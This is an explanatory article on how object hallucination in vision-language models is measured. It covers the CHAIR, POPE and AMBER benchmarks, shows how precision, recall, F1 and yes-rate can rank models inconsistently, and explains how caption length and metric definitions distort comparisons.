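# How vision-language models are tested for hallucinated and missing objects, and why the scores disagree

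## What an object hallucination is and how presence scores are calculated

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph or a description of it. Current versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen are examples. These models sometimes report things that the photograph does not show, which researchers call hallucinations. To measure how often this happens, researchers have built dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of images and questions with a fixed scoring rule. The same models often rank differently from one benchmark to the next, partly because benchmarks differ in which errors count and which formula turns the counts into a score.

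*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides their work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of lists of numbers, often one list for each small square of the image. A language model processes this sequence together with the words of the request, then writes its answer piece by piece. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers at that time joined a ready-made vision encoder to a ready-made language model and then trained the two to work together. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are single networks that learned from text and images together, according to *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to 2026. In both designs, each piece of the answer depends on the image and on everything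 written so far, so a model that has mentioned a desk and a monitor can go on to mention a keyboard that isn't in the image.

### Invented, missed and misnamed objects

An object hallucination is a statement that an object is in the image when it is not. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), a dataset of about 155,000 texts with the hallucinated words marked, distinguishes object hallucinations from errors about attributes, relationships and scenes. An attribute hallucination gives a real object a wrong property, such as describing a brown shelf as white. A relationship hallucination gets the link between two objects wrong, such as saying that a man is holding an apple that is on the table beside him. A scene hallucination is a wrong statement about the weather, the place or the location ("sunny", "office", "outdoors"). *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen,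 Min and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies relationship errors as scene-level errors and a wrong number of objects as an object-level error. Scene hallucination rates from two papers may therefore count different kinds of error.

A model can also miss an object that is there. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, call this an omission hallucination and call the invented object a fabrication hallucination. In one example, a person holds a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains a spoon. In another, the photo shows a toilet, and the model answers "yes" when asked about a sink that isn't there. They argue that the two errors have different causes. The model's attention, a measure of how much each image region weighed in its computation, was strongest around the spoon, so they attribute the miss to low confidence in a feature that the encoder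 had detected. They attribute the invented sink to training data in which sinks and toilets often appear together. The attention map is at most suggestive, because a model can attend to a region without identifying what is there. But the two errors need separate names even if their causes are the same, because a model that mentions fewer objects may invent fewer and miss more. Most benchmark builders use "hallucination" only for an invented object, and the other error can simply be called a miss.

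Papers disagree on how to classify a misnamed object, such as a cat that the model calls a "dog". Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Hal-Eval*, count this as a subtype of object hallucination called misidentification. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the same mistake as an attribute error. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared descriptions of 200 images by nine models released between 2017 and 2025. They counted a wrongly classified object as a hallucination for the four older models but not for the five newer ones, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They conclude that the newer models have almost eliminated hallucinations on these images. The fall is probably real, but the narrower definition lowers the newer models' hallucination counts, and the prompt asked for one-sentence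 descriptions, which leave little room for invented objects.

Automatic scoring against a list of labels usually has no category for misnamed objects. If a model calls a cat a dog, "dog" counts as an invented object because it is not on the photo's list, and "cat" counts as a miss because it is on the list but not in the description. One mistake is therefore scored as two errors. A test made up of yes-or-no questions may not detect the mistake if none of the questions is about a dog.

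In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) point out that a description can mention an object without claiming it is in the picture, as "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people. They had five open models describe 2,000 random photos each. Such mentions made up 1.3% of all object mentions by LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and between 4.2% and 5.0% for the four newer models. The share of asserted objects that were hallucinated fell from 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5 to between 5.7% and 8.9% for the newer models. Standard scoring counts about half of the mentions that make no claim as hallucinations, which hardly affects LLaVA-1.5's score but accounts for a sizeable part of the newer models' measured error.

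### Descriptions, questions and judge models

Most tests need ground truth, which is a set of labels, usually made by people, that record what each image contains. The most common source is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a photo collection from 2014 with labels for 80 everyday object categories such as dog, car and dining table. Chen and colleagues list 27 benchmarks for image-to-text models, 14 of which use COCO wholly or in part. Reusing its labels saves a great deal of work, but the tests then don't check objects outside the 80 categories, and they mark a correct answer wrong when the annotators overlooked the object. Jiang and colleagues add that developers often train their models on COCO material, so a test on COCO photos may be a poor measure of how a model handles unfamiliar photos.

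Free-form description is the test closest to ordinary use. The model receives a request that names no object, such as "Provide a detailed description of this image", and a program extracts the object words from the reply and compares them with the image's labels. The result depends on the program's word list and the length of the reply. A model that writes two sentences has fewer chances to name an absent object than one that writes ten.

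A presence question asks about a named object, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The model answers "yes" or "no", which makes scoring easy. Li, Wu and colleagues say that most benchmarks for vision-language models use yes-or-no or multiple-choice formats for this reason, but warn that language models can beat random guessing on such formats without seeing the question. The difficulty also depends a good deal on which absent objects are chosen, since a question about a giraffe that is absent from a kitchen is easier than one about an absent fork.

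Some benchmarks instead use open questions and have a language model, called the judge, score each answer. In MMHal-Bench, which has 96 handwritten questions, GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and Chen and colleagues cite 94% agreement between its grades and human ones. In principle, a judge can correctly interpret a phrase such as "a bench for people to sit on", which a word list cannot. Li, Wu and colleagues report that grades from language models track human grades better than other automatic methods do, but that they shift when the provider updates the judge or somebody rewords its instructions. An agreement figure such as 94% therefore applies only to the version of the judge and the instructions that were tested.

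### From four counts to a score

Every answer to a presence question falls into one of four groups. A "yes" about a present object is a true positive (TP), and a "yes" about an absent object is a false positive (FP), or hallucination. A "no" about an absent object is a true negative (TN), and a "no" about a present object is a false negative (FN), or miss. The usual scores are all calculated from the number of answers in each group.

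| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | share of all answers that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of reported objects that are really present |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of present objects that the model reports |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of questions about absent objects that get a "yes" |
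| Yes-rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | share of all questions that get a "yes" |

Precision and recall can also be calculated for free-form descriptions, where a reported object is one that the text mentions. Accuracy and the false-positive rate are harder to calculate because they require a count of true negatives, and a description leaves out countless absent objects.

The formulas are a safer guide than the prose in the original papers, which sometimes describes them incorrectly. Li, Du and colleagues, who introduced the presence-question benchmark POPE, explain precision and recall as the shares of correct answers to questions whose right answer is "yes" and "no" respectively. But for mPLUG-Owl, an open model from 2023, they report a precision of 51.71%, a recall of 99.53% and a yes-rate of 96.23% on a test where half the questions asked about objects that were present. The model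 therefore answered about 99.5% of the "yes" questions correctly and only about 7% of the "no" questions, so the published numbers follow the standard formulas and the explanation is wrong. Jiang and colleagues repeat the mistake in nearly the same words.

Suppose two models each answer 100 presence questions, 50 about objects that are in the image and 50 about objects that are not. Model A over-reports objects and Model B misses them.

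| | Model A (over-reports) | Model B (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 48 | 32 |
| False negatives | 2 | 18 |
| False positives | 18 | 2 |
| True negatives | 32 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| Recall | 96% | 64% |
| F1 | 82.8% | 76.2% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 4% |
| Yes-rate | 66% | 34% |

Both models make 20 errors, so they have the same accuracy. Model A has the higher F1, even though it hallucinates nine times as often. This happens because F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), weights the two kinds of error equally and leaves out true negatives. A model gets credit for finding a spoon but not for correctly saying that a sink is absent. A model that answers "yes" to all 100 questions has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers "no" has the same accuracy and an F1 of zero. For hallucination in particular, the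 false-positive rate is the more useful measure to check first, followed by recall, which shows whether a model with a low rate also misses many objects that are present.

The scores also depend on the ratio of present to absent objects in the questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) includes a test with three absent objects for every present one. If Models A and B kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 100 questions with that ratio, A would have 24 true positives and 27 false positives, and B would have 16 and 3. F1 would fall to 63.2% for A and 72.7% for B, which would put B ahead of A although neither model's behaviour had changed. Their accuracy would now differ too, at 72% for A and 88% for B, while a model that always answered "no" would reach 75%.

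This is why careful papers report the yes-rate alongside the other scores. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, a yes-rate far above 50% points to over-reporting, and one far below it points to misses. The yes-rate does not measure skill, since a model that answered by coin toss would have a yes-rate of about 50%. Work on other two-way judgements separates skill from a leaning towards "yes" or "no" by using the same two rates under different names. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if two photos show the same individual animal, calls recall the hit rate and the false-positive rate the false-alarm rate. Combining the two rates can give an adjusted score that corrects for this leaning, and Models A and B would have the same adjusted score.

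Some newer models still lean strongly towards one answer. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 86.9% of the portraits and recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned just as strongly towards "real". These figures are for detecting generated faces and do not carry over to object presence, but they show how much two recent models can differ on the same either-or question.

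### How to tell whether two tests agree

To compare two benchmarks, researchers run the same models on both and calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

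The Spearman rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order of the models. One ranks the models on each test, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties among n models, calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order is the same on both tests, and −1 means it is reversed. The two measures can differ greatly, as in an example with five invented models.

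| Model | Score on test 1 | Rank | Score on test 2 | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90 | 1 | 70 | 4 | 9 |
| W | 88 | 2 | 74 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 86 | 3 | 78 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 84 | 4 | 82 | 1 | 9 |
| Z | 60 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The Pearson correlation of the same scores is 0.90, because Model Z does poorly on both tests. The tests rank the other four models in exactly opposite orders. A high Pearson correlation in a comparison that includes one very weak model can therefore be almost useless for judging which of the good models is best.

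Spearman's ρ can also be misleading when few models are compared. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, and a gap of half a point between their scores may be enough to cause the swap. The sign of ρ also depends on whether both tests score in the same direction. If one reports a hallucination rate (lower is better) and the other an F1 score (higher is better), perfect agreement gives a ρ of −1.

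## CHAIR: counting invented objects in image descriptions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is a widely used measure of how often free-form descriptions mention objects that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for captioning models that wrote one sentence of about nine words. Researchers now apply the same count to vision-language models that write a paragraph or more, and many of the problems with CHAIR scores come from this change.

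Before CHAIR, researchers mostly scored a caption by how closely it resembled captions people had written for the same photo. For one photo, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. Another model correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". CIDEr, a standard measure of resemblance, scored the first caption 0.87 and the second 0.54.

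### From a caption to a score

To calculate CHAIR, a program splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person". A special rule covers two-word names such as "hot dog", which would otherwise count as a mention of a dog. The program discards words that match no category and compares the remaining objects with a list of what the photo contains.

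Rohrbach and colleagues build that list from both COCO's labels and the human captions, because each source has gaps. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables. People who write captions leave out many objects. An object counts as present if either source includes it. Using only one source inflated the hallucination rates. Two later papers mention only one source. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) mentions the labels, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions the human captions. If their code follows these descriptions, their scores will be higher than under the original rule.

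CHAIR consists of two rates:

per-object rate (CHAIRi) = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

per-caption rate (CHAIRs) = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

For the caption with the bench, the program finds three objects.

| Word in the caption | COCO category | In the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| woman | person | yes |
| cell phone | cell phone | yes |
| bench | bench | no |

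The per-object rate is 1/3, or 33%, and the caption counts as hallucinated. The other caption mentions two objects, both present, so both of its rates are zero. The per-object rate is 1 minus precision. Neither rate reflects objects the caption misses.

To score a whole test set, the original method divides the total number of hallucinated objects in all captions by the total number of objects mentioned. AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, also calls its score CHAIR, but it calculates a rate for each image and averages the rates, so the two scores are not comparable. Suppose one caption mentions 2 objects and another mentions 10, and each includes 1 hallucinated object. The original method gives 2/12, or 16.7%, while AMBER's gives (50% + 10%) / 2, or 30%.

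In the 2018 tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Rohrbach and colleagues also had people rate captions of 500 images. Adding the absence of hallucination to the CIDEr score raised its correlation with these ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. The gain is modest, but it suggests that CHAIR measures something people care about that resemblance measures miss.

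### Why longer descriptions score worse

The 2018 study found no obvious link between caption length and hallucination, but its models all wrote short captions. The link became clear once models could write at length. Li, Du and colleagues gave five open models from 2023 two instructions with nearly the same meaning: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Each cell in the table gives the numbers for the two instructions in that order.

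| Model | Per-object rate (%) | Per-caption rate (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 35.8 → 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

Rewording the instruction changed the scores far more than the ranking. Four of the five models wrote more under the second instruction, and their scores got much worse. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT changed places on the per-object rate, though only 0.6 points separated them each time. On the per-caption rate, mPLUG-Owl went from 7 points better than LLaVA to 14 points worse. The rest of the order stayed the same on each rate, and the rank correlation between the two instructions was 0.9 for both.

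The per-caption rate rises with caption length even if the model's accuracy on each object stays the same. If every mentioned object has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others, a caption with two objects has a 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% chance of containing a hallucination. With ten objects, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The per-object rate would stay at 5% in this example. It rises with length only if later mentions are wrong more often, which they are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared the positions of hallucinated and real objects in descriptions of 5,000 COCO photos. If you pick a hallucinated object and a real one at random, the hallucinated one comes at a later position in its description 83% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 74% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 72% for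 Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 50% by chance. This may be because models infer further objects from those they have already written, or because descriptions begin with large, obvious objects and end with small or doubtful ones.

CHAIR scores also depend on the output length limit, which developers set in tokens (words or parts of words). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows a common protocol that asks for a detailed description and allows 512 tokens. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) uses limits of 64 and 128 tokens. When the limit rose from 64 to 128, LLaVA-1.5's per-caption rate rose from 25.2% to 56.2% and MiniGPT-4's from 24.8% to 35.0%, widening the gap between the models from 0.4 to 21.2 points.

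A model that writes short captions therefore has an advantage. InstructBLIP had by far the best scores in the test by Li, Du and colleagues, but its captions were only about eight words long. *HallE-Control* (2023) reports that InstructBLIP mentioned an average of 0.8 objects per sentence. A model that names only the most obvious object will rarely be wrong, and one that names no objects has a perfect per-caption rate of zero.

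### Comparing models at the same length

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, examined how much of an instruction's effect comes from the length of the text it produces. They gave 12 models 25 instructions each and had them describe 256 COCO photos. The length of a single model's descriptions could vary widely. For example, InstructBLIP's averaged 11 words under some instructions and 100 under another.

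Wei and colleagues plotted each model's hallucination rate under each instruction against the average caption length. The points lay close to a straight line, with correlations of at least 0.91 for the per-caption rate and at least 0.75 for the per-object rate in every model. They conclude that instructions affect hallucination mainly through length. This fits the data, although an instruction that asks for more detail may also lead a model to mention objects it is less sure of.

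Their method, LeHaCE, uses the fitted line to estimate each model's hallucination rate at a chosen length ℓ:

h(ℓ) = βℓ + α

β = Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²

α = h̄ − βℓ̄

Here ℓᵢ and hᵢ are the average length and the hallucination rate under instruction i, and ℓ̄ and h̄ are the averages over all instructions. The slope β serves as a second score because it measures how many percentage points each extra word adds to the rate. For InstructBLIP's per-caption rate, β is 0.531 and α is −5.015, so the estimated rate is 0.531 × 20 − 5.015 = 5.6% at 20 words and 37.5% at 80 words. The table gives the per-caption rates of five of the models.

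| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 37.5% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.2% | 15.3% | 24.5% | 33.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 0.23 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.2% | 21.7% | 35.1% | 48.6% | 0.67 |
| LLaVA | 14.5% | 20.3% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 0.29 |

Controlling for length makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking still depends on the length chosen. InstructBLIP is the best of the 12 models when descriptions are 20 words long but only seventh at 80 words, while LLaVA moves from eleventh to fourth. Gemini-Pro-Vision, the only proprietary model in the test, overtakes InstructBLIP at about 28 words and is the best at 80. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between the two lengths is only about 0.4 across the 12 models.

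The fitted scores depend much less than the raw averages on which instructions a researcher chooses. With sets of five instructions, the standard deviation of Qwen-VL's per-caption rate across sets was 34% of the mean when Wei and colleagues averaged the raw rates, and 5% when they used the fitted line. Three instructions are too few, and with three the line was less stable than the plain average for LLaMA-Adapter-v2. Some scores are also extrapolated, such as Lynx's score at 20 words, because its captions never averaged fewer than 35.

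The choice of photos also affects the scores. At 80 words, Gemini-Pro-Vision's rate was 21.8% on COCO photos but 58.4% on NoCaps, a collection with many objects outside the COCO categories, and its rank fell from first to eighth. Wei and colleagues attribute the generally higher rates on NoCaps to the use of COCO photos in training.

A simpler correction is to divide by length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens:

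100 × Σhₙ / ΣTₙ

where hₙ is the number of hallucinated mentions in caption n and Tₙ is its length in tokens. This needs only one instruction. But it does not fully remove the effect of length, because later mentions are less reliable, and a model can improve its score by adding words that name no objects.

### Measuring what a description leaves out

Another remedy is to report recall or F1 alongside CHAIR. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 and marks some of the CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable. When Jo and colleagues raised the token limit from 64 to 128, LLaVA-1.5's per-caption hallucination rate more than doubled, but its F1 rose slightly, from 68.5% to 70.6%, because the longer descriptions also mentioned more of the objects in the photos. If their F1 uses 1 minus the per-object hallucination rate as precision, recall rose from about 55% to 62%.

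This matters most for methods meant to reduce hallucination. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) applied six such methods to three open models from 2023 and early 2024. The per-caption rate and recall had a correlation of 0.73, so methods with fewer hallucinations also tended to mention fewer real objects. None of the six both lowered hallucination and raised recall, but two methods lowered hallucination without losing recall. This suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, although both methods come from the same research group as the study.

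Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a measure of coverage into their benchmark, *AMBER*. Its 1,004 photos come from the website Unsplash and from a part of COCO without public labels, so models are less likely to have seen the labels in training. Annotators listed the visible objects in each photo, including background such as carpet and floor. The lists cover 337 kinds of object, more than four times as many as COCO's. Annotators also listed absent objects that would fit the scene.

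The model receives the request "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its answer and discards any, such as "side" and "distance", that are not among the 337 objects. In the formulas below, R is the set of objects in the description, A is the set of objects in the photo, H is the set of likely but absent objects, and n is the number of objects in a set.

| Measure | Formula for one description | Meaning |
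|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 1 − n(R ∩ A) / n(R) | share of mentioned objects that are absent |
| Cover | n(R ∩ A) / n(A) | share of present objects that the description mentions |
| Hal | 1 if CHAIR is above 0, otherwise 0 | whether the description contains any hallucination |
| Cog | n(R ∩ H) / n(R) | share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely but absent ones |

The benchmark averages each measure over all photos. These are the results for five of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, in percent:

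| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 |

GPT-4V, the proprietary model in the test, had the lowest share of hallucinated objects and the highest coverage. But a larger share of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's, probably because it mentioned more objects. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points, longer descriptions had higher coverage and were more likely to contain a hallucination.

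Cog is harder to interpret, because it is low for any model that hallucinates little. Dividing Cog by CHAIR gives a rough estimate of the share of hallucinated objects that were on the annotators' list. This share was about five in six for MiniGPT-4 and less than one in four for CogVLM. The models also differed in what they invented, as open models often added people, while GPT-4V tended to add background such as sky, sun and clouds. CHAIR on COCO photos would not count sky, sun or clouds, because they are not among COCO's 80 categories.

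Object HalBench computes the two CHAIR rates on COCO photos, under the names response-level and mention-level hallucination. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated 25.9% of its object mentions on Object HalBench but only 7.9% on AMBER. Differences in the photos, object lists and ways of averaging could all contribute to this gap.

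The two Object HalBench rates can also move in opposite directions. HALVA, a training method meant to reduce hallucination, lowered the mention-level rate of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 22.1% to 12.8% but raised its response-level rate from 44.6% to 47.3%. Nam and Jeong's own method cut the 7B model's CHAIR score on AMBER from 7.9% to 1.8%. They leave Cover out of their main comparison, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from mentioning fewer objects. The model improved slightly on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, which suggests that the drop didn't come only from saying less.

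### Words that match but make no claim

Word matching can cause errors because it ignores context. Wang and colleagues found that their program could mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. The colour caused so many false alarms under CHAIR that Chen, Yang and colleagues excluded "orange" from their main results.

Mentions that don't assert an object's presence, such as the people in "a bench for people to sit on", are a larger problem. Hsu and colleagues built a benchmark, NAME-Bench, to measure how scoring methods treat them. It contains 25,497 object mentions from COCO photo descriptions of up to 128 tokens, written by LLaVA-1.5 and the same four newer models. GPT-4o read each description without the photo and decided whether the description asserted that the object was there. COCO's labels determined whether the object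 was in the photo. Two people checked 250 of the mentions, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 90.9% of the time on average.

The benchmark covers four kinds of mention that make no claim:

- **Purpose:** the object is what something is for, as with the bench.
- **Depiction:** the object appears only in a picture or as a logo, as in "a painting of a ship".
- **Negation:** the description denies that the object is there, as in "no cars are visible".
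- **Hedge:** the description offers the object as a possibility, as in "possibly a remote control".

CHAIR counted between 46% and 54% of these mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. It did not count the rest, mostly because the object was in the photo. Using a language model to read the descriptions, as the benchmark THRONE does, largely solves the problem for negations but not for hedges or depictions.

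The effect on the total score depends on how many real hallucinations there are. Of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 make no claim, and CHAIR counts about 25 of these as hallucinations. The other 950 include about 63 real hallucinations, of which CHAIR counts 43. So 25 of the 68 mentions that CHAIR counts as hallucinations, or 37%, make no claim. This share is between 28% and 37% for the four newer models but about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

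CHAIR misses 20 of the 63 real hallucinations in this example because it also accepts objects mentioned in the human captions, while NAME-Bench uses only COCO's labels. Some of the 20 are probably objects that COCO's annotators overlooked.

The 28–37% range also depends on whether hedges, the most common kind for three of the four newer models, count as claims. Many readers would take "possibly a remote control" as a weak claim, and counting hedges as claims would lower the figure. But the direction of the bias is still a concern for anyone who uses CHAIR to track progress because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a developer could improve a model's score by making it hedge or deny less often, without changing how many absent objects it asserts.

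## POPE: asking yes or no whether an object is present

Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in 2023 as an alternative to CHAIR, because CHAIR scores changed so much with the wording of the instruction and the length of the description. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, so a program only has to find "yes" or "no" in each answer. Papers from 2026 still report POPE scores, but current models rarely answer "yes" when the object is absent, and some researchers have looked for harder photos.

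### Three ways to choose the absent objects

The usual version of POPE has 500 COCO photos, each with more than three labelled objects. Every photo comes with six questions, three about present objects and three about absent ones. In student slides for a university course, Sayera, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a photo that shows a person, a bicycle and a bus. Three of the questions are about each of these objects in turn, starting with "Is there a person in the image?" The other three questions depend on how the benchmark picks absent objects.

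| Version | Rule for choosing three absent objects | Choice for this photo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any categories that are not in the photo | sheep, broccoli, tennis racket |
| Popular | the most frequent categories in the whole dataset that are not in the photo | dining table, chair, cup |
| Adversarial | the absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the photo | dining table, motorcycle, truck |

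Li, Du and colleagues based the popular and adversarial rules on the objects that four open models invented when describing COCO photos. On average, the ten most frequent COCO categories made up between 42% and 55% of a model's invented objects. If the models had invented all 80 categories equally often, the figure would be 12.5%. In photos with a dining table, the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables made up between 56% and 66% of the invented objects.

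The two rules often pick the same objects, such as the dining table in the example. Of the first 50 absent objects in the published adversarial questions, 11 are cars and 7 are dining tables, so the adversarial version largely tests a few very common objects. POPE also asks about only six of the 80 categories per photo, whereas a later version, POPE-C, asks about all of them.

### The first results

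Li, Du and colleagues used POPE to test the five open models from 2023 that they had tested with CHAIR. Each cell gives the percentage for the random version, then for the adversarial version.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 → 74.4 | 89.3 → 78.5 | 55.2 → 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 → 66.6 | 78.9 → 71.4 | 54.8 → 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 → 50.8 | 68.7 → 67.0 | 95.4 → 99.1 |
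| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 → 50.7 | 68.1 → 66.8 | 96.2 → 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 → 50.0 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Three of the five models answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions. In the random version, LLaVA said "yes" 2,861 times out of 3,000. It correctly reported 1,497 of the 1,500 present objects, but it also reported 1,364 of the 1,500 absent ones. Its F1 is

2 × 1,497 / (2 × 1,497 + 1,364 + 3) = 68.7%

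LLaVA's F1 score is only two points above the 66.7% that a model would get by always answering "yes", which gives perfect recall and 50% precision. Answering at random also ignores the photo, but gives an F1 of about 50%. A bias towards "yes" therefore raises F1, which is odd for the main score of a hallucination test.

This can even reverse the ranking of two models. To show that POPE also works on unlabelled photos, Li, Du and colleagues built a version with labels from SEEM, a tool that automatically outlines and names the objects in a photo. On the adversarial questions, MiniGPT-4 answered 61.9% correctly and LLaVA 49.8%, no better than chance. But LLaVA had the higher F1, at 66.4% against MiniGPT-4's 62.7%.

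The choice of absent objects strongly affected the better models' results. InstructBLIP's recall stayed at 93–94% in all three versions, but its false-positive rate, calculated from the published scores, rose from 16% with random objects to 31% with popular ones and 45% with adversarial ones. F1 fell by only 11 points because it also counts the present objects, which InstructBLIP still recognised.

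### How much the wording matters

To show that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, Li, Du and colleagues gave LLaVA four wordings of the presence question, such as "Does the image contain a dog?" and "Can you see a dog in the image?", and four wordings of the request for a description. F1 on POPE ranged from 66.7% to 68.7% (standard deviation 0.78 points), while CHAIR's per-object rate ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% (standard deviation 3.22 points).

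This is weak evidence because LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question. Its F1 would stay close to 66.7% under any wording that still led it to answer this way, even if the wording affected which objects it recognised. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have been a better choice for the test because they gave both "yes" and "no" answers.

The POPE paper compares the yes-or-no answers of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP with the models' own descriptions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only 5 of them in its descriptions. It mentioned 1,034 objects and answered "yes" for 961 of them, or 93%. InstructBLIP had no mismatches in either direction. So these models rarely denied an object they had described. The comparison doesn't cover absent objects that get a "yes" but never appear in a description, which POPE would count as hallucinations and CHAIR would not.

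### What one point means on a nearly solved test

Accuracy on POPE is now mostly in the high eighties. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models on 600 of the questions and found accuracies between 79.5% and 88.5%. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B came first on the paper's own mix of four types of task, but on POPE it scored 87.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.5%. That gap of 1.5 points amounts to nine answers, seven of them in the adversarial version. With 600 questions, the standard error at around 88% accuracy is about 1.3 points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better.

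The full benchmark has 3,000 questions per version, according to *ESC* (2026), so a one-point gap in accuracy between two models is 30 answers. Chance is more likely to produce that gap when the models answer more questions differently. If they differ on 150 questions, with one model right on 90 and the other on 60, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If they differ on 600 questions and the split is 315 to 285, the gap is still one point, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than 20% of the time. Papers that report only the two accuracies omit how many questions the models answered differently, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

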